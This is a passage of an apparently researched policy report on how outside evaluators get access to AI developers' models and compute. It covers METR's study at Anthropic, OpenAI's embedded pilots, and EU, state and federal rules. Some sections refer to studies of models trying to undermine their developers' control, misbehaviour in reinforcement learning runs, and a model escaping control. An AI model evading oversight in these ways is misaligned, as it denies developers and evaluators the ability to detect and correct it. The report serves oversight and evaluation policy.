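METR stresses how much internal data it received, while Lorica says that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Both accounts can be right, because a company can share an unreleased model's benchmark scores without letting an outsider use the model freely.

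No account of the project describes METR giving agents a research task on Anthropic's computers. The evidence METR lists consists of company data and interviews. METR used its tokens mostly for data analysis, so it could have run some small trials as well. But two and a half people could hardly have prepared and run a controlled test on a large cluster in eleven weeks alongside their other work. The published estimate of the speed-up comes from benchmark scores, so it does not depend on such a test.

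METR has run its own experiments elsewhere, including the uplift pilot and the tests of public models by Kinniment and colleagues. In the pilot, METR assigned models at random and gave everyone the same task, so the difference between the groups came either from the models or from chance.

Records from a working company do not isolate the effect of AI. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic changed its models, staff, training methods and computing power all at once, and METR had to judge afterwards how much each had contributed. Evaluators on site could reduce the uncertainty by asking the company to randomly assign comparable small projects to the newest model or an older one. Researchers would lose some time on projects assigned to the older model, but METR might learn more about the effect of AI from a few dozen projects than from another fifteen interviews.

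Opinions are a poor replacement for such a trial. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to the upper figure of ten in Cotra's estimate. Such self-reports are unreliable, which limits how much the agreement supports the estimate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's own claims

METR also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its Risk Reports of February and August 2026. Such a review takes less access than a full assessment, since the company has already chosen the questions and made its argument.

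In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It considered Anthropic's staff survey a weak basis for the conclusion and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, long before it automated research completely.

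METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

METR published two versions of this review. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated version accounts for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR recommends the original, which shows readers both Anthropic's first argument and the corrected one. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the Risk Report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its internal tests of AI research. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

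By August, the disagreement was about the threshold rather than the evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's products, and AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR received a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. It again agreed that the risk was low, but did not agree that the models were clearly below the early-warning threshold.

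Brinsa compares the public version, in which Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", with the private one, in which its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

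The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because some of Anthropic's duties begin at 2. The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold and how likely the company thought the estimate was to be wrong. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out, which is a good reason to give reviewers the private text.

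Anthropic's public position has since moved closer to METR's. Cotra reports that the company said in its early November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company has already crossed it.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared these staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work for long periods inside the large banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

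These are the best terms any outside evaluator is known to have had at a leading AI company in 2026. How much they improve on earlier terms depends on how much the "narrow" right to redact lets Anthropic withhold. METR's study of Anthropic's research, which began two months before the announcement, let the company redact anything non-public. A narrower right would make little difference if Anthropic still considered most of the evidence about its research speed too sensitive to publish.

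A bank examiner also has legal authority that METR lacks, and the bank cannot give the job to a more agreeable organisation. METR works inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. OpenAI signed separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on its task, each organisation gets some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the staff responsible. The first assessments cover alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and safeguards, but not how well agents do AI research or how fast OpenAI's research is moving.

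The table compares METR's study of Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose evaluators have described their terms in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Speed of AI research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |
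| Computing | Free tokens | Tools and compute for independent testing | Compute costs, devices and workspace |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether redactions affected its findings | Its working conditions, questions it could not assess, and the effect of redactions | Refused requests for access, and the effect of restrictions |

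Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, explains the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts, and run some of their own tests. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

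OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Each embedded staff member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is unavoidable, but a company could also use it to keep out a well-informed critic, so it would help if evaluators reported rejected staff as well as rejected requests.

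The most important restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. A similar rule would defeat much of the purpose of an AI research test, which matters most for unreleased models. Evaluators could run the worked test on such a model but could not publish the score until the model was released, if it ever was.

Transluce will give its unredacted report to both OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access and redactions to the committee. This is better than a report that only the assessed team can read, but it is a weaker check than a regulator or a court would be, because the committee belongs to the foundation behind OpenAI.

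Apollo Research plans two reports, one on whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their developers' control, and one on what happens in testing and internal use. In its announcement, Apollo describes its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires the same access that employees have. It calls the new project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, which suggests it does not think it has reached that standard.

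*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is sensible because an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from people who disagree with the company. Suppose an engineer told evaluators that somebody had quietly restarted a bad run of the worked test. The evaluators could publish this if the cluster's job list showed the restart. Otherwise, they would need OpenAI to confirm a fact that embarrassed it. These terms therefore make complete logs even more valuable than the hosting procedure suggests.

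METR's first assessment at OpenAI examines misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities and can experiment with checkpoints, within the limits of that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring. OpenAI has thus fixed the subject but left METR free to choose the questions within it. This gives METR more freedom than Transluce, which reviews tests that OpenAI wrote.

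Goodfire's role is closest to that of a contractor, and Mowshowitz says it looks much like contract work. Its specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, will help monitor and debug training runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's recent interest in buying the company is still relevant.

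OpenAI can also ask for publication delays. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to a study of last year's training data but more to a test of research ability, because the company's staff may have already replaced the tested model by the time the score is published.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

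Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Access to such messages could be especially useful for a study of research speed. They might show what a company's formal records of experiments and compute use leave out, such as who had the idea, how often people had to correct an agent, and which failures nobody wrote up. Messages also contain private conversations and many trade secrets, so a developer has stronger reasons to protect them than to protect a list of training jobs.

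Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, though his own view is milder. He is glad that credible organisations are doing useful work at OpenAI, which admitted them voluntarily, but he does not think the programme meets Altman's promise and worries that the company is retreating from it.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

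The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with short pilots, but it does not explain all the restrictions, because Anthropic had announced broader access for METR a month earlier. The pilots have only just begun, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027. By then, readers will be able to see which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce also plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. This would make them easier to compare with other evaluators' terms.

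### Studies of records and tests of agents

None of these projects was a large-scale test of how well agents do AI research. METR's work at Anthropic was a study of records and interviews. Apollo and METR can run experiments at OpenAI, but these are meant to find out whether models misbehave. Transluce will mainly check tests that the company designed.

The pilots are long enough for a large test. The complete evaluation would occupy a cluster of 64 nodes for about four months, the length of Apollo's stay. Even six weeks would leave time for a rehearsal and three runs with one model. OpenAI has agreed to supply compute to Apollo and Transluce, so the principle of using a developer's computers for outsiders' experiments is no longer in dispute. To run the worked test, evaluators would need an agreement that covers research ability and promises them a specific number of GPUs.

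Without such a test, METR's report can show that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but not what the company's agents can do alone. If agents planned hundreds of experiments and experienced researchers rejected the bad ones, the company's records would show many successful experiments and rapid progress. Without that correction, the same agents might waste most of a week on 512 GPUs.

Records cover real work over many months, including decisions about research directions that no one-week test can reproduce. But they are hard to publish, because the most informative ones describe how the company does its research. The worked test's main result is a single number, which a developer may dislike but which reveals little about its methods. Another developer could also host the same test, whereas METR can use records to compare Anthropic's acceleration with OpenAI's only if OpenAI opens similar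 ones.

Evaluators with employee-like access could combine the two methods. They could use the records to find a research project that the company's staff finished after the model's training data ends, give agents the same starting recipe and computing power, and have them work without human help. The staff's result would serve as the human baseline, so nobody would have to repeat the project. The evaluators would have to keep the agents from looking up the answer in the company's files.

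## What laws and commitments oblige developers to provide

Evaluators gained internal access at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 because the companies agreed to it. To run the worked test without the companies' consent, evaluators would need a right to the unreleased model, 512 GPUs and several weeks to use them. The European Union has come closest to creating such a right, in a voluntary code. California and New York laws mainly require developers to publish information, and the US Congress has not yet passed the bills that would go further.

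### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is law. It obliges companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them for "systemic risks", but it leaves the details open. The code describes one way to comply. In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list what a signatory must give the teams that evaluate a model:

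- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its reasoning, its internal values and the version with the fewest safety restrictions
- information such as relevant training data and earlier test results
- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods
- compute budgets that allow for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs", along with enough staff and engineering support

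The chapter also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. An outside team can therefore cite the code when it asks a developer for GPUs.

However, the code doesn't specify how much compute is adequate. A developer could argue that the passage covers only the compute for running the model under test, which is all that most evaluations need. Evaluators could reply that signatories must also test a model with tools equivalent to those it will have in use. If a company's agents already run experiments on hundreds of GPUs, a test on one GPU doesn't meet that requirement.

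The 20 business days are just enough for the worked test if the developer supplies more than one cluster. On 512 GPUs, a rehearsal and three runs with one model would take all four weeks, leaving no time to design the test or analyse the results. With 1,536 GPUs, the three runs could take place at the same time, and the evaluators would have two weeks for everything else.

A signatory could also choose a different kind of test. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, but not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. One of those four is loss of control, which can come from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". A company would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring research ability, but it could still decide that a small test was enough.

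Signatories may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as a model they have already assessed. Among other things, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains. A new frontier model should rarely meet this condition. The second is when a signatory searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could easily apply to the worked test, because few outsiders have experience of training on hundreds of GPUs.

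Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluators' express permission. This rule would help with the privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe. In a hosted run of the worked test, the evaluators would want the developer to keep complete logs, so they could give permission for everything except the scoring text.

The code sets weaker requirements for models that a company uses only internally. Signatories must complete the full assessment at least before they put a model on the market, but during development they can use lighter tests that need not meet the standards above. A company's researchers could therefore work with a new model for months before any outsider was entitled to test it.

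### How the EU enforces the code

The European Commission can fine providers that break the AI Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that the Commission intends to focus on whether signatories follow the code and offers them "increased trust" in return. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, though, and a company that has not signed it can try to satisfy the Act in another way.

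An evaluator that gets too few GPUs has no claim of its own under the code. It could complain to the Commission's AI Office, whose staff would need to know a lot about large training jobs to judge whether 64 nodes were necessary. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and hire technical staff much faster.

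### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its most extensive duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, since the law does not require it to give anyone model access, compute or testing time.

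The law could still make a voluntary promise enforceable, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a company's framework promised evaluators 64 nodes for each new model, the company would break the law by refusing to provide them, though it could avoid that risk by leaving the promise out.

SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" only if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. The law still covers a developer with one model above it, but the reporting duties for individual models apply only to models above the threshold.

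New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's approach and requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it gives outside evaluators no right to models or computing. This outcome is typical of the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments to June 2026, found that modest bills close to industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed.

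*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes another California proposal, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Auditors inside a company would be well placed to ask for a large test. But an audit can consist of checking documents and interviewing staff, so their position would not necessarily entitle them to use the company's computing cluster.

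### Bills in the US Congress

None of the federal bills on frontier AI is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no duty to supply GPUs in any of them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external use. That would close the gap in the European code, since outsiders would test a model before the company's researchers relied on it.

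The draft would also give the government a direct use for the worked test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to their development, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a ban, officials would need to know whether a company's agents can do research without people, and company records alone may not show that.

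Most of these measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace measured on *TasteVal*, models' efficiency at choosing experiments would double six more times before the evaluators arrived. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, includes a request from the sponsors for comments on the text, so there is still time to add a term on compute.

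Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent verification organisations would do the testing instead of government staff. Those organisations would probably have budgets closer to METR's than to a government's, so a provision on compute for testing would matter more in these two bills than in the SAFE AI Act.

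Two earlier proposals show that the need for a developer's compute depends on who does the testing. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would make testing before release compulsory for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would take place in a programme at the Department of Energy, which would have less need of a developer's GPUs because it owns some of the world's largest supercomputers. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, relies instead on compulsory third-party audits, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), and private auditors have no such machines.

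Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company. The companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but only if it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A finding that agents could run a company's research would not by itself require a report. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

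### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the steps as voluntary. Each company promised to have internal controls, to have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and to have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

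In December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* as 31 December for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that reviews its paperwork but never runs a model.

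OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access, which is harder to meet than the accord. OpenAI's promise of compute to Apollo Research comes from an agreement between the two organizations, so other evaluators cannot rely on it.

### Agreements with government institutes

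The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Wccftech says they cover research, testing and evaluation, and include access to major models before release. In May 2026, large technology companies agreed to share models with the US government for national security reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Neither set of agreements has any publicly known terms on computing power.

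The US government has written a framework for reviewing models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that taking part is voluntary and that the White House would not publish the details. If the framework gives government testers a fixed period or an amount of compute, independent evaluators cannot cite those terms as a precedent while they remain unpublished.

The UK AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, so it too depends on developers' consent. The British government's 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding and do not specify an amount of compute for tests. The institute can instead get compute from the national AI Research Resource.

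| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Model access for outsiders | Compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes, with two exceptions | "Adequate", no amount | At least 20 business days for most tests |
| California SB 53 | Law | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | No duty | No duty | No duty |
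| California Assure Act | Bill | Auditors inside companies | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | None reported | Before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | None reported | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | None reported | None reported |
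| Anthropic's draft | Privately circulated draft | Registered evaluators | None reported | Periodic assessments |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor | None reported | Auditor hired by 31 December, no date to finish |
| US institute's 2024 agreements | Voluntary | Government only | None reported | Before release |
| UK memoranda | Voluntary | Government only | No amount | No fixed period |

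### Should developers have to supply compute?

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends outside evaluation as an answer to the concern that companies evaluate their own models. But when a test includes training runs, a right to access the model achieves little without GPUs. If the law leaves outside evaluators to find their own GPUs, they will run small tests, and developers will design and score all the large ones.

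The largest developers could easily spare the computing power for these tests. A thousandth of Anthropic's research computing for a year would be enough for all twelve runs of the worked test, based on the earlier rough estimate. A legal duty to provide GPUs would also make evaluators less dependent on goodwill, since a company could not withdraw them after an unwelcome finding.

Smaller developers have a much better case against a duty to provide a fixed amount of compute. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training at that threshold would cost about $24 million at $3.49 per GPU-hour. Three runs of the worked test would add $900,000, or almost 4 per cent, to that cost, compared with 0.4 per cent for a model trained with ten times the compute. The code's drafters assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but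 warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Slaughter and May reported in 2025 that industry bodies had called the external assessments in a draft of the code "burdensome", even without a duty to provide compute.

Scaling the duty to the developer's size would deal with most of this objection. A developer with 5,000 research GPUs would have to provide 43,800 GPU-hours if the duty were a thousandth of its yearly capacity, enough to run 32 nodes for a week. Its agents would take a smaller version of the worked test, but they would probably also work on smaller clusters in the company's own research.

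Secrecy is a reason to limit what outsiders see, but not to refuse them GPUs. For tests on a public recipe, a developer could rent a separate cluster for the evaluators and connect it to the unreleased model through a monitored relay. Governments could also reduce their own secrecy, since developers cannot budget for a duty they are not allowed to read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports complaints from smaller AI companies about the unpublished review framework.

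Delay is harder to avoid. Three simultaneous runs hold up a release by at least a week, though testers can rehearse beforehand on an older model. The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before internal use. If every new internal version had to wait a week, a company's researchers could lose access to their best tool for several weeks a year. A regulator could limit this delay by requiring the large test only when a quick one showed a clear jump in ability.

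Lawmakers may also be asking for tests that nobody knows how to run. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that do not yet exist. A statute that specified 512 GPUs and 168 hours would be based on a guess and could soon be as outdated as RE-Bench.

It would make more sense for a law to require developers to provide compute to outside testers and let a regulator set the amount each year. One workable rule would give these testers at least as much compute as the developer's own staff used to test research ability. A developer could get around this by shrinking its own tests, so the rule would also need a minimum, such as a fixed share of the developer's research compute.
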